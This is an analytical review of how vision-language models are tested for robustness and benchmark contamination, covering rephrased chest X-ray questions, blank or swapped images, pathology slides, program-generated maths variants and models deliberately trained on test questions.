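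Having a model reason at length doesn't reliably make it more stable. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* tests how models rate a robot's progress when the instructions are paraphrased. Switching on reasoning made GPT-5.1's ratings steadier but made Claude Sonnet 4.6's less steady and less accurate. When Saxena and colleagues tested models on distorted images from MMBench, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-4B lost about as much accuracy as the ordinary version, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B lost slightly more than its ordinary version.

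No one seems to have published a test of Rosenfeld and colleagues' full set of image changes on a leading 2026 model, so we don't yet know whether such models change their answers less often than GPT-4o when a picture shifts by a few pixels.

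## Medical images and answers that ignore the picture

Doctors can ask about the same finding in many ways, and a model should give the same answer each time. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested this on chest X-rays and found that rephrasing a question flipped the answer 3% to 37% of the time, depending on the model. One fairly steady model usually gave the same answer even with a blank image in place of the X-ray. A low flip rate can therefore mean that a model reads the image reliably or that it hardly uses the image.

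### Rewording questions about chest X-rays

PSF-Med has 26,850 questions about X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, most of which ask whether a particular finding is present. GPT-4 wrote five or six paraphrases of each question. GPT-5-mini was then told to keep a paraphrase only if it would have the same yes/no answer as the original for every possible chest X-ray. This rule is strict because two questions can have the same answer for one image and different answers for another. After this filtering, 92,856 paraphrases remained. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with GPT-5-mini on 458 of 500 pairs, but there was no formal human review.

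Flip rates on the American X-rays differed elevenfold, from 3.3% for a fine-tuned version of Google's MedGemma-4B to 36.8% for RadFM, a radiology model from 2023. Without the two fine-tuned versions, the lowest rate was 6.7%, for the ordinary MedGemma-4B, and the difference was about fivefold. The version with the lowest flip rate was less accurate than the ordinary model on the Spanish X-rays, where it got 40% of the questions right compared with 59%.

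The kind of rewording mattered about as much as the choice of model. Replacing a term with a synonym, such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax", flipped 6% to 8% of answers, and restructuring the sentence flipped 10% to 15%. Changing how the question asks about presence or absence, for example from "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?", flipped the most, 25% to 35%. Some of these flips may be reasonable, since a radiologist could see a faint sign of pneumonia and still not conclude that the patient has it.

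The filtering of the paraphrases that used negation is also unclear. The judge reportedly rejected 93.3% of them, yet the final set lists 16,714. GPT-4 would have had to write about 250,000 to leave that many, but it can't have written more than about 161,000 paraphrases of all kinds.

Sadanandan and Behzadan traced some of MedGemma-4B's flips to the formality of the question. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that was strong for formal wording ("Is there radiographic evidence of cardiomegaly?") and weak for casual wording ("Big heart?"). Formal questions tended to get more cautious answers. Suppressing the pattern lowered the flip rate from 15.6% to 10.8% and accuracy from 78.2% to 76.9%. Rewriting every question in one standard form before asking it lowered the flip rate to 12.4% and needs no access to the model's internals.

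### The 500 hardest questions

Sadanandan and Behzadan tested two general-purpose models on only the 500 questions from the American set that had caused the most flips across models. The flip rate was 19.3% for GPT-5-mini and 22.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Because of how the questions were chosen, these rates aren't comparable with the 6.7% for MedGemma-4B.

Suppose a model flips on 30% of the questions it finds ambiguous and on 2% of the rest. If 10% of the full benchmark is ambiguous to it, its flip rate is 4.8%. If 60% of a hard selection is ambiguous to it, its flip rate there is 18.8%. Converting one rate into the other requires knowing how much harder the selection is for that particular model. This difference is especially uncertain in PSF-Med because different models tended to flip on different questions, with an average correlation of 0.07.

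Running every model on the same 500 questions wouldn't be entirely fair either, because the questions were selected based on certain models' flips, so those models would do badly. A random sample would avoid this problem. GPT-5-mini may also have had an advantage, because it had already judged these paraphrases to be equivalent.

Selecting which questions to keep can distort accuracy just as much. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) cleaned three benchmarks by removing every question that any of three leading models had answered correctly without the image. On one, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. The cleaning had removed questions the model got right by luck, leaving those on which its first guess was wrong.

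### Removing or exchanging the image

Sadanandan and Behzadan ran two more tests to find out whether steady answers were based on the X-ray. In one, they replaced the X-ray with a blank image and counted how often the answer stayed the same. In the other, they replaced it with a different patient's X-ray and counted how often the answer changed.

| Model | Flip rate under paraphrase | Same answer with a blank image | New answer with another patient's X-ray |
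|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 85.0% | 19.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% | 26.4% |

MedGemma-27B had the lowest flip rate, and its answers depended least on the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest a trade-off between stability and use of the image, but three models are too few to establish one. CheXagent also doesn't fit the pattern, because it had the highest flip rate but its answers depended less on the image than MedGemma-4B's did.

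The two MedGemma models also rank in the opposite order in the paper's main results, with flip rates of 6.7% for the 4B model and 10.6% for the 27B model. Part of the discrepancy may come from counting flips per paraphrase in one place and per question in another. The image tests also used 2,499 American questions about whether a finding is present, while the filtered benchmark has only 956 of that type.

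Both tests are also hard to interpret because a good model should often keep its answer. Suppose 20% of the X-rays show the finding. A perfect model would give different answers to two randomly chosen X-rays only 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). If it had to answer about a blank image, it would presumably say no, which would match its original answer 80% of the time. MedGemma-27B's 85% is therefore not alarming by itself. To interpret it, the tester needs to know the right answer before and after the images were exchanged.

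### A model that always says yes

A model's answers can be stable without being grounded, that is, without depending on what the image shows. In an extreme case, a tester asks whether a lung has collapsed in each of 100 chest X-rays, 50 with a collapsed lung and 50 without. The tester words the question five ways for each X-ray, and the model answers yes all 500 times. Its flip rate is zero. Its accuracy and worst-case accuracy are both 50%, because it gets every wording right for the patients with a collapsed lung and every wording wrong for the others. If the benchmark contained only patients with a collapsed lung, the model would score 100% and look accurate as well as stable. It would still answer yes if the tester replaced the X-rays with blank images or other patients' X-rays.

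*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, on 2,548 yes/no questions. All 2,513 of its usable answers were yes. On the part of the test where every finding was present, the text-only model MedGemma-27B-text scored 91.8%. That was 4.5 points higher than Gemma-4-26B, which was given the X-rays and was the most accurate vision-language model on the whole test. On a larger part with a roughly equal mix of present and absent findings, MedGemma-27B-text scored 46.4%.

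A model that sticks to its answer when challenged hasn't necessarily used the image. In *Conviction Without Evidence*, Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) gave a leading model 60 questions from an Italian medical exam, with either the real image or a blank one, and then challenged its answers. When they told it that three specialists disagreed, it abandoned 94.4% of its answers with the real image and 98.1% with the blank one. When they only asked it to reconsider, it abandoned fewer answers with the blank image (51.8%) than with the real one (62.5%), though that difference could be due to chance.

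### Pathology slides

*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) reports four controlled tests of models that work with pathology slides, which are scans of tissue samples. Two cover survival prediction and tumour classification. The other two examine whether answers to multiple-choice questions depend on the slide and whether they stay the same when the wording changes.

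The team used 1,227 questions for the first of these. SlideChat, a model built for whole slides, answered 74.82% correctly with the slide and 74.41% without it, a difference of about five questions. Giving it the wrong patient's slide made no measurable difference either. The accuracy of a second model, WSI-LLaVA, fell only a few points when the slide was missing or wrong, but the drops were too large to be due to chance.

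SlideChat must have learned to answer these questions without using the slide. Its underlying language model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 43.52% without the slide, barely above the 40.7% from always choosing the most common answer letter. Training it into SlideChat added about 31 points, none of which depended on the slide. According to *Navigating Gigapixel Pathology Images with Large Multimodal Models* (2025), the benchmark's questions came from the same process that produced SlideChat's training data, so the model could have learned which answers usually go with which questions even if no test questions leaked.

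*Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect from specialised training. On one benchmark, the pathology model Patho-R1-7B beat the general model it was compared with by 11.5 points when both had the image, but by 17.3 points when neither did. The training had taught the pathology model more about which answers were likely than about how to read tissue.

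Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also moved each answer option to a different letter, which significantly lowered accuracy for both slide models. Accuracy fell much further when they replaced the correct option with "none of the above", which then became the right answer, and SlideChat dropped below the 40.7% baseline. A model that had recognised the tissue should have been able to reject the remaining options. The drop is consistent with a model picking the most familiar option, although some models may just be reluctant to choose "none of the above".

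In the rewording test, the team compared SlideChat, two general vision-language models and a text-only model. Paraphrasing changed 8% to 23% of the answers, but gains and losses cancelled out, so the accuracy of all four models stayed the same within the margin of error. SlideChat was the most stable, so a ranking by flip rate would have put it first even though its accuracy didn't depend on the slide. It still changed a quarter of its answers when the team varied only the sentence that introduced the question.

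Paraphrasing sometimes lowers accuracy. In *Knowing or Guessing?* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the accuracy of one version of LLaVA-Med on closed radiology questions fell from 75.4% to 61.9% after the questions were reworded. But GPT-4o wrote new answers along with the new questions, so some of the questions may have tested something slightly different from the originals. The models had also been trained on the original benchmarks' training questions, which would make unfamiliar wording harder for them.

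### Why a blank image is not enough

Leading general models also do well on medical benchmarks without seeing the images. Asadi and colleagues found that four of them kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy across six medical and general benchmarks when the images were removed. A small text-only model trained on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark outscored every leading vision-language model on the benchmark's held-out test and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

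These results show that models can often guess the answer from the text of a question, but not that they ignore a picture when they have one. A model may guess well from the patient's history and still correct its guess after seeing the scan. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 175 questions that clinicians had chosen because answering them requires the image. Without the image, GPT-5 scored 37.7%, well above the 20% expected from random guessing, but with the image it scored 66.3%.

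The result also depends on how a model reacts to a missing picture. GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the same questions without the image, mostly because it refused to answer. That makes it look far more dependent on images than GPT-5, but the real difference may be that GPT-4o is less willing to guess. The wording of the prompt matters too. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored lower on most types of question when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they didn't mention the missing image. Two testers who remove the same images could therefore report different scores for the same model because they prompted it differently.

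### Tests in which the answer should change

A test that keeps the right answer the same needs to be paired with one that changes it. A model that reads the image should keep its answer in the first test and change it in the second. A model that always says yes passes the first test but fails the second on every question it originally got right. A model that answers at random may change its answer in the second test, but it will also change answers in the first.

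Lotfinia and colleagues built such a pair by exchanging X-rays between patients. In one version, the replacement X-ray came from a patient with the same status for the finding in question, so the right answer stayed the same. In the other, it came from a patient with the opposite status. The table shows how many of each model's originally correct answers changed in each version. The last column is the second figure minus the first, which is zero for any model that gives the same answer to every image.

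| Model | Changed when the right answer stayed the same | Changed when the right answer changed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 |

(Gemma's difference is based on slightly fewer cases than its other two figures.)

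LLaVA-Med and Mistral rank as the most reliable models by the first column and the least reliable by the second. The other three clearly used the X-rays, but they still kept about half of their answers when the new X-ray had made those answers wrong.

Replacing the whole image changes everything in it, including the patient's build and the quality of the scan. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) instead used an editing model to paint over only the marked lesion, such as a polyp or a tumour, in 219 images. As a control, they painted over an area of the same shape elsewhere in each image, leaving the lesion intact. A model that relies on the image should stop reporting the lesion after the first edit but still report it after the second. A model that reacts only to signs of editing would respond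 to both edits in the same way.

The nine commercial models in this test included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. They were right on 83% to 89% of the images that showed a lesion, but reported a finding on 41% to 62% of the images from which the lesion had been erased. When the team showed them a plain grey image, none reported a finding and all asked for a better picture. A blank-image test alone would have suggested that their answers depended on the lesion.

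Some of the erasures were faulty. Medical specialists examined 36 of the altered images and still saw the finding in 16, so a model that reported it there may have been right. The problem remains when those 16 are excluded. On the other 20, the nine models still reported the finding 43% of the time, though with so few images the margin of error is about 12 points either way.

Gurram and colleagues trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on images edited in this way. The training helped it handle erased lesions, but not tell unedited frames with a polyp from those without one. MedScope-4B reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions as present and was still right on 85% of the images that showed a lesion. The researchers then tested it on 103 pairs of unedited frames, each pair from a single colonoscopy video, with a polyp in one frame and none in the other. On these pairs, it did no better than the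 model they had started from.

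## Generated variants with new correct answers

Editing a photograph leaves some doubt about the new correct answer, as with the medical images in which specialists could still see the erased lesions. For a graph or diagram, a program can draw the picture and calculate the answer from the same numbers, so the two should always match. DynaMath (Zou et al., ICLR 2025) does this for 501 mathematics questions. The best models of 2024 answered about 65% of the variants correctly, but got all ten variants of a question right for only 35% of the questions.

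### How a program writes the variants

Zou and colleagues call each of the 501 questions a seed. They took 227 seeds from existing datasets and collected or wrote the other 274. Science and engineering students noted how they would solve each one, and the team turned these notes into a Python program for each seed. Each time they run, 470 of the programs draw a new picture, while the other 31 change only the text.

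Seed 78 shows the V-shaped graph of y = |x − a| and asks whether the function is differentiable at x = 0, meaning whether it has a definite slope there. The only point without one is the corner of the V, at x = a. The program therefore has three steps:

1. Choose a value for a.
2. Draw the graph with its corner at x = a.
3. Set the answer to "no" if a is zero and "yes" otherwise.

The table works through three possible values.

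| Value of a | Position of the corner | Correct answer | A model that always answers "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x = 0 | No | Right |
| 2 | x = 2 | Yes | Wrong |
| −3 | x = −3 | Yes | Wrong |

GPT-4o behaved much like the model in the last column. It was right when the corner was at x = 0 but wrong on eight of nine shifted graphs, where it still described the corner as being at x = 0. A fixed benchmark with only the unshifted graph would have given it a perfect score.

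Other programs change angles, types of function, colours, the links in a network or the times on a boarding pass. Eighty-seven programs can each produce more than a million variants, but 36 can produce no more than ten, so some variants in the test may be identical.

Calculating the answer removes most of the doubt about it, but a mistake in a seed's program could make the answer wrong in every variant. A figure can also be hard to read. If a were 0.1, few people could tell that the corner wasn't at zero.

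### Average and worst-case accuracy

Zou and colleagues tested 14 models on ten variants of each seed question, 5,010 variants in all. Worst-case accuracy here is the share of seed questions for which a model answers all ten variants correctly.

| Model | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Worst case as a share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.8% | 35.3% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 34.7% | 54% |
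| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 60.5% | 26.9% | 44% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 55.1% | 28.3% | 51% |
| InternVL2-76B | 54.0% | 24.6% | 46% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 42.1% | 13.8% | 33% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 16.6% | 1.8% | 11% |

If GPT-4o's errors had been spread randomly across all the variants, it would have got all ten variants of a seed right for only about 1% of the seeds (0.637¹⁰). Its errors were instead concentrated on certain seeds, though it still got 44% of the variants right on seeds where it made at least one mistake.

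Twenty students scored 77.3% on a separate set of two variants per seed, which is low for variations that the team describes as posing no challenge to humans. The score also doesn't show how often a person who can solve one variant fails another, which would be the most useful comparison.

The paper reports that models do worse at higher school levels, with average accuracy on undergraduate questions of only 36.8% for GPT-4o and 33.3% for Claude. These figures are probably wrong, because Claude's worst-case accuracy on the same questions is 33.5%, and worst-case accuracy can't be higher than average accuracy. The overall scores imply undergraduate averages of about 65% for GPT-4o and 68% for Claude, slightly better than on the high-school questions.

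### Repeating the same wrong answer

In Seed 12, the model has to give the period of a wave shown in an image. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept answering 2π, even when the program changed the period to π or 4π. Zou and colleagues call this memorisation, and found it in about seven (4.1%) of 171 questions that Claude got wrong. But textbooks give 2π as the period of the ordinary sine function, so Claude could have learned to expect it without ever seeing this question.

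The team also prompted the models to reason from the image and avoid memorised answers. GPT-4o's average accuracy rose by 1.9 points and its worst-case accuracy by 1.4. However, GPT-4o still got shifted graphs in seed 78 wrong, and Claude still answered 2π.

### Separating random error from sensitivity

Running the same variant repeatedly can show whether a failure is more than random variation. In seed 78, GPT-4o was right in every repeat on the unshifted graph but wrong in 90% of repeats on one of the shifted graphs. With ten repeats of each, two equally difficult variants would produce a split this uneven only about once in 8,400 tries.

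For the benchmark as a whole, Zou and colleagues argued from the models' high match rates (the share of repeated answers that agree with the first) that random variation couldn't explain the low worst-case scores. But a match rate for one repeat isn't comparable with the chance of getting ten variants right in a row.

Suppose a model can solve a fixed set of seeds and gives the right answer to each variant of those seeds with probability c. It never solves the others. Then

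worst-case accuracy = average accuracy × c⁹

The table uses each model's match rate as a rough value for c.

| Model | Match rate | Worst case expected from random errors alone | Actual worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 92.5% | 30% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.1% | 37% | 34.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 98.9% | 50% | 28.3% |
| InternVL2-76B | 99.0% | 49% | 24.6% |

Random errors could in principle explain most of the gap between average and worst-case accuracy for Gemini and GPT-4o, but less than a quarter of it for the other two models. The calculation probably overestimates the role of chance, because answers are likely to vary most on questions that a model can't solve anyway.

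The repeated runs also provide direct evidence of real sensitivity. On 21.8% of the seeds, GPT-4o could solve some variants but failed at least one in the same way on every repeat. The figure was 18.4% for Gemini, 28.3% for InternVL2-76B and 29.9% for Qwen2-VL-72B. Some of these cases rest on only five repeats, and a model that gets a variant wrong 80% of the time will be wrong on all five about a third of the time.

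The team also set the models to produce their most likely answer each time. With that setting, a model that is almost undecided between two answers may still give the same one on every run. Repeating the test with ordinary random sampling would show which failures are near-ties. The simplest baseline would be ten runs of a single variant, scored the same way as ten different variants.

### When one variant is harder than another

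Even when a model fails a variant repeatedly, the cause may only be awkward numbers. Seed 34 asks for the area of a parallelogram. In one variant, the base is 19 feet, the slanted side is 8 and the top is shifted sideways by 3, so the height is √(8² − 3²), or about 7.416. If the slanted side were 5, the same use of the Pythagorean theorem would give a height of exactly 4, which is much easier to calculate.

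Zou and colleagues examined 169 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures and classified 18.9% as calculation errors, which they attribute to the randomly chosen numbers. Misreading the figure was more common, at 33.1%, and reasoning errors made up 26.6%. In the parallelogram question, Claude used the slanted side as the height, which would give the wrong area whatever the numbers were.

A few harder variants can greatly lower worst-case accuracy. If a model has a 98% chance of getting each of ten easy variants right, it gets all ten right 82% of the time. If three of the ten are harder and its chance on each of those is 70%, it gets all ten right only 30% of the time, although its average accuracy is still about 90%. To correct for this, a tester could restrict the programs to numbers that work out neatly, or have people solve all ten variants and compare the results.

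Another option is to let the model run code, which should remove most arithmetic mistakes. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested this on 1,000 text-only school mathematics problems with changed names or numbers. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost only 1.3 points when it reasoned in words, and running code didn't make it more robust. The arithmetic was probably too simple to be the main obstacle, so the result is weak evidence about DynaMath's harder questions.

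### Scores of newer models

More recent models score much higher on DynaMath. Alibaba Cloud lists 86.8% for GPT-5.2, 86.3% for its own Qwen3.5-397B, 85.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 79.7% for Claude Opus 4.5. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 27B* page lists 87.7% for that smaller model in the same family. These are probably average accuracies, and all are above the students' 77.3%.

You can't tell from an average whether the newer models have become reliable. At 86.8%, a model makes about 1.3 mistakes per ten variants. Its worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from zero, if it made at least one mistake on every seed, to about 87%, if all its mistakes were on the same few seeds. No one seems to have published worst-case scores for the leading models of 2026. Wizwand's *Visual Mathematical Reasoning on DynaMath worst*, a leaderboard that collects results from other sources, mostly covers small open models.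 It lists Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 21.8% and OpenMMReasoner, another 7B model, at 34.9%, which is about the same as GPT-4o.

Because the dataset is public, developers can also train on its questions. To look for signs that this would help, Zou and colleagues showed GPT-4o three variants as worked examples before testing it on a fourth. Its accuracy rose only from 64.5% to 65.3%. Training on thousands of variants might help far more, particularly if the model learns the method for solving each seed question.

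### Adding or replacing facts

Because no formula can calculate what a photograph shows, Zhang and colleagues keep the photograph and change which facts a model needs to answer the question. They published this method, Knowledge-Enhanced Benchmark Evolution (KBE), at the 2026 ICML conference as *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation via Knowledge-Enhanced Benchmark Evolution*.

GPT-4o first turns each item into a graph of linked facts. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as (image, shows, birds) or (woodpecker, is a type of, bird). Some facts come from the picture and others from general knowledge. GPT-4o then marks the facts needed to answer the question, including at least one from the picture.

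The system can change the question in two ways. When the original answer isn't a noun, it replaces knowledge by picking a different chain of facts that starts at the image and ends in a noun. In a picture of a man in a cowboy hat, the chain could lead from the man to his horse, the path and the mountains, so a question about the hat becomes one about where he is riding. To add knowledge, the system finds a fact about the current answer and makes the other end of that fact the new answer. It can repeat this up to three times.

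Difficulty is measured by the number of facts needed. On the OK-VQA benchmark, the average rises from about three to six after three additions. The table shows the accuracy of the five models tested on OK-VQA and a related benchmark, A-OKVQA.

| Model | OK-VQA, original | One fact added | Two added | Three added | A-OKVQA, original | Three added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 53.5% | 36.5% | 31.5% | 29.5% | 60.8% | 25.3% |
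| Claude | 52.3% | 46.0% | 41.8% | 37.6% | 57.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 47.6% | 42.1% | 39.2% | 60.1% | 36.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.9% | 41.6% | 36.9% | 32.9% | 59.0% | 32.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.4% | 42.2% | 37.7% | 33.0% | 57.4% | 30.9% |

Scores should fall as facts are added, even without contamination. If a model has probability p of answering the original question correctly and probability q of recalling each added fact, its probability of answering correctly with n added facts is p × qⁿ. GPT-4o's drop on OK-VQA fits a q of about 92%. LLaVA-OneVision kept only 68% of its score after the first addition, but 86% and 94% of its preceding score after the next two. The larger first drop could come from memorisation, missing knowledge, or the model being adapted to the short, everyday answers of the original benchmark.

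The number of facts needed to answer a question is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty. In the woodpecker example, the question about taxonomic order leads to one about the birds' typical habitat (forests) and then one about the main vegetation there (trees). The last question requires the most facts from the graph, but a model could guess "trees" for almost any woodland bird, perhaps without looking at the picture.

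Human reviewers judged 95% of 150 generated items to be reasonable questions, so faulty items probably explain little of the larger drops. A bigger concern is that GPT models supplied the new facts and wrote the questions, and GPT-4o judged the answers. GPT-4o was third on the original OK-VQA and second on A-OKVQA, but first on both after every addition. It may have an advantage on questions built from facts that a GPT model already knew.

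### New photographs and questions

*MMBench-Live* replaces both the image and the question, and keeps only the type of task. Its system searches for recent pictures that suit each of MMBench's tasks, such as reading text or comparing objects. A model then writes a question, an answer and a plan for finding that answer in the image. Other programs carry out the plan, for example by detecting objects, estimating depth or reading text. A language model that can't see the picture works out an answer from the programs' written results, and the system keeps the question only if this answer matches the original one.

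People checked samples of the finished questions and found 96% of the answers correct. One error came from a picture of toy cars in a tilted grid. The programs found the right colours and positions, but the language model mistook a row for a diagonal. A full update takes one to two hours and costs about $30, far less than writing 5,900 questions by hand.

The model used to generate the questions may also affect the results. The team built a second version with Qwen3 and Qwen3-VL in place of the GPT models. Five of the six models tested scored two to three points lower on it, while Qwen3-VL-8B scored two points higher and moved from third place to first.

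### What each method can detect

The table compares these methods with changes that keep the original answer.

| Method | Source of the correct answer | What a failure may reveal | Suitable items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-preserving change | The original item | Sensitivity to wording or appearance | Almost any |
| Program-generated variant | A calculation | A method that works only for some values | Graphs, diagrams, charts and puzzles |
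| Added or replaced facts | A language model's knowledge | Missing knowledge or reliance on the old answer | Photographs of familiar things |
| New image and question | A model's answer, checked with other programs | Inflated scores on the old benchmark | Photographs, maps and signs |

GPT-4o would probably still have answered "no" to a recoloured or bordered version of the unshifted graph in seed 78, and it would have looked reliable. Moving the corner exposed the mistake because it changed the correct answer. But when a model fails after both the numbers and the picture have changed, the tester can't tell which change caused the failure. A program can separate the two effects by first redrawing the figure with the same numbers and then changing the numbers.

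Answer-preserving changes are much easier to apply to a large existing benchmark than changes that produce new answers. DynaMath needed a separate program for every seed question, and Zou and colleagues left out questions with very complex images because they were too difficult to generate. They suggest that language models could write future programs, with people checking the results.

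## Models deliberately trained on the test questions

When a published model scores lower on altered questions, outsiders usually can't check whether it had seen the originals. Some researchers therefore train a model on the test themselves and compare it with a version that never saw it. In a study presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, Park and colleagues found that models trained on the test did much worse when a new picture changed the right answer, while models that hadn't seen the test did slightly or much better. Shuffling the answer options, which keeps the right answer the same, failed to detect some of the heaviest memorisation.

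### Why known exposure is stronger evidence

In a finished commercial model, the questions that leaked may also be older, easier or more popular than the rest, and any of these could affect the score. An experimenter who controls the training can give the same questions to two versions of one model that differ only in what they have seen:

effect of exposure = (accuracy of the exposed model) − (accuracy of the unexposed model)

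The comparison is fairest if the unexposed model gets as much extra training on similar material. Otherwise, the difference could come from the extra training rather than from the exposure. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) met this condition in a text-only experiment with 2,048 new database and Python tasks. Each task had four options, and the right one depended on a private record that no model could work out. One copy of each model trained on the records for half the tasks and a second copy trained on the records for the other half, so each copy served as the control for the other.

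Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the type of task. The average gain was 6.3 points on both the original wording and a paraphrase, and 4.1 points after Singh changed the layout of the databases and programs. But the models had learned which value belonged to which code, not the text of the tasks, so there was little reason to expect a paraphrase to disrupt their memory.

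### Generating a picture with a different answer

Park and colleagues trained two open models, LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on the test questions of RealWorldQA or MMStar. MMStar has 1,500 multiple-choice questions, selected because they can't be answered without the picture. Training lasted one, two or three epochs (passes through the questions). Some runs updated the model's own weights, while others used LoRA, a method that needs fewer computing resources because it keeps those weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

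The team then made a new version of each item:

1. A program picks one of the wrong options at random to be the new right answer.
2. GPT-4o receives the question and the new answer, and writes a detailed caption for a picture in which that answer is correct. If the question asks how many people are in the image, the caption might add more people.
3. An edge detector traces the outlines in the original picture.
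4. The image generator Flux draws a new picture from the caption. An add-on called ControlNet keeps it close to the old outlines.
5. A person discards the item unless the question has one clear answer in the new picture.

The team had to give GPT-4o the question and the new answer. When GPT-4o described the original picture without them, the generated images often lacked the detail that the question was about.

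The last step removed many items because Flux is poor at drawing text and complicated shapes, so many of its pictures didn't match the new answer. For RealWorldQA, 440 of 765 items remained. For MMStar, the paper's text gives 478 of 1,500, but its percentages fit 495, the number in one of its tables.

### Results on MMStar

The table shows percent accuracy on the MMStar items that remained. In the last column, a model gets credit for an item only if it answers correctly in every rotation of the options.

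| Model | Original | New picture and answer | Every option order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, clean | 62.0 | 78.2 | 56.0 |
| LoRA, 1 epoch | 78.4 | 71.3 | 55.0 |
| LoRA, 3 epochs | 96.0 | 63.6 | 55.8 |
| Language model retrained, 1 epoch | 89.9 | 60.4 | 82.6 |
| Language model retrained, 3 epochs | 99.0 | 56.0 | 92.7 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, clean | 37.8 | 69.3 | 26.1 |
| LoRA, 3 epochs | 54.3 | 38.2 | 55.6 |
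| Standard training, 3 epochs | 50.7 | 37.0 | 22.0 |

The clean version of Qwen2-VL scored 16 points higher on the new pictures than on the originals, while the most heavily contaminated version scored 43 points lower. Both answered the same new items, so difficulty can't explain why the contaminated version scored 22 points below the clean one on them.

The contaminated Qwen2-VL scores are identical to those listed elsewhere in the paper for models trained on a mixture of six benchmarks. MMStar made up only 13% of that mixture. The conclusion is the same for training on MMStar alone, where the paper lists a fall from 97.2% to 49.1% after three epochs.

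Even the 99% model seems to have used the new picture on most of the new items. If it had always repeated its memorised answers, it would have got almost all of them wrong, but it scored 56.0%, compared with 78.2% for the clean model. If the two models were otherwise equally capable, the 99% model repeated the old answer on about 28% of the new items. Park and colleagues note that a contaminated model may answer both versions correctly if the new picture looks very different from the old one.

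Memorised answers don't fully explain LLaVA's results. Standard training raised its score from 37.8% to 50.7%, the increase expected from memorising about a fifth of the items. If it had repeated the old answers to all those items and matched the clean model on the rest, it would have scored about 55% on the new pictures, but it scored 37%. Training repeatedly on a small set of questions may also have damaged its general ability. Testing a model trained in the same way on similar questions from outside the test, like the second copy in Singh's experiment, would show how much of the loss is unrelated to leaked answers.

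### Shuffling the answer options

Rotating the options lowered the 99% model's score by only 6.3 points, about the same as the clean model's drop of 6.1. A tester who relied on this check would have concluded that the 99% model was clean, even though it had been trained three times on the test.

The same check worked very well on the LoRA versions of Qwen2-VL. Rotating the options lowered the score of the version trained for three epochs by 40 points to 55.8%, almost exactly the clean model's score under rotation. The likely reason is that the LoRA model learned which letter goes with each question, which is useless once the options move. The retrained language model seems to have learned the content of the answer, which it could find under any letter.

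The pattern was reversed for LLaVA, with rotation detecting the models with standard training but not the LoRA models after two and three epochs. LLaVA's score after three epochs of LoRA rose under rotation, from 54.3% to 55.6%. That shouldn't be possible if the original order is one of the rotations, so the figure may be wrong or the two scores may come from different runs.

Song and colleagues detect contamination on multiple-choice questions mainly by shuffling the options, moving the right answer to a different letter each time. They tested this on three versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that they had trained on ScienceQA test items, with the items added at the beginning, middle or end of the training data. Shuffling lowered the three contaminated models' scores by 3.4, 2.1 and 3.3 points, while the clean model's score stayed the same. The drops grew as the team added more of the test items to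 the training data, from 10% of them to 50% and then 100%.

But shuffling removed only about a third of the nine-point inflation, leaving the contaminated models an average of 5.9 points above the clean one. Some of the remaining gain may be real learning. When the team instead added 2,000 questions from ScienceQA's separate training set, the test score rose by 2.9 points, and 2.3 points of that gain remained after shuffling.

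The drops are also small for a test of 1,340 questions. In a separate run, shuffling the options switched about 22% of LLaVA's answers from right to wrong or wrong to right, which implies a standard error of about 1.3 points for the change in accuracy. Song and colleagues nevertheless count any drop between 0.2 and 1.6 points as "minor" leakage. Several models in that group, such as VILA1.5-3B with a drop of 0.5 points, can't be distinguished from a model with no leakage.

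Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drop of 5.3 points on 2,000 ScienceQA training questions is too large to be chance. Song and colleagues interpret it as extensive leakage. A preference for certain letters could also contribute, because shuffling the options changes how often the right answer falls on those letters. Developers normally train on a benchmark's training set, so this result is weak evidence about whether the model had seen the test questions. On those questions, the drop was 2.4 points. The team also acknowledges that a developer could defeat the check by shuffling the options during training.

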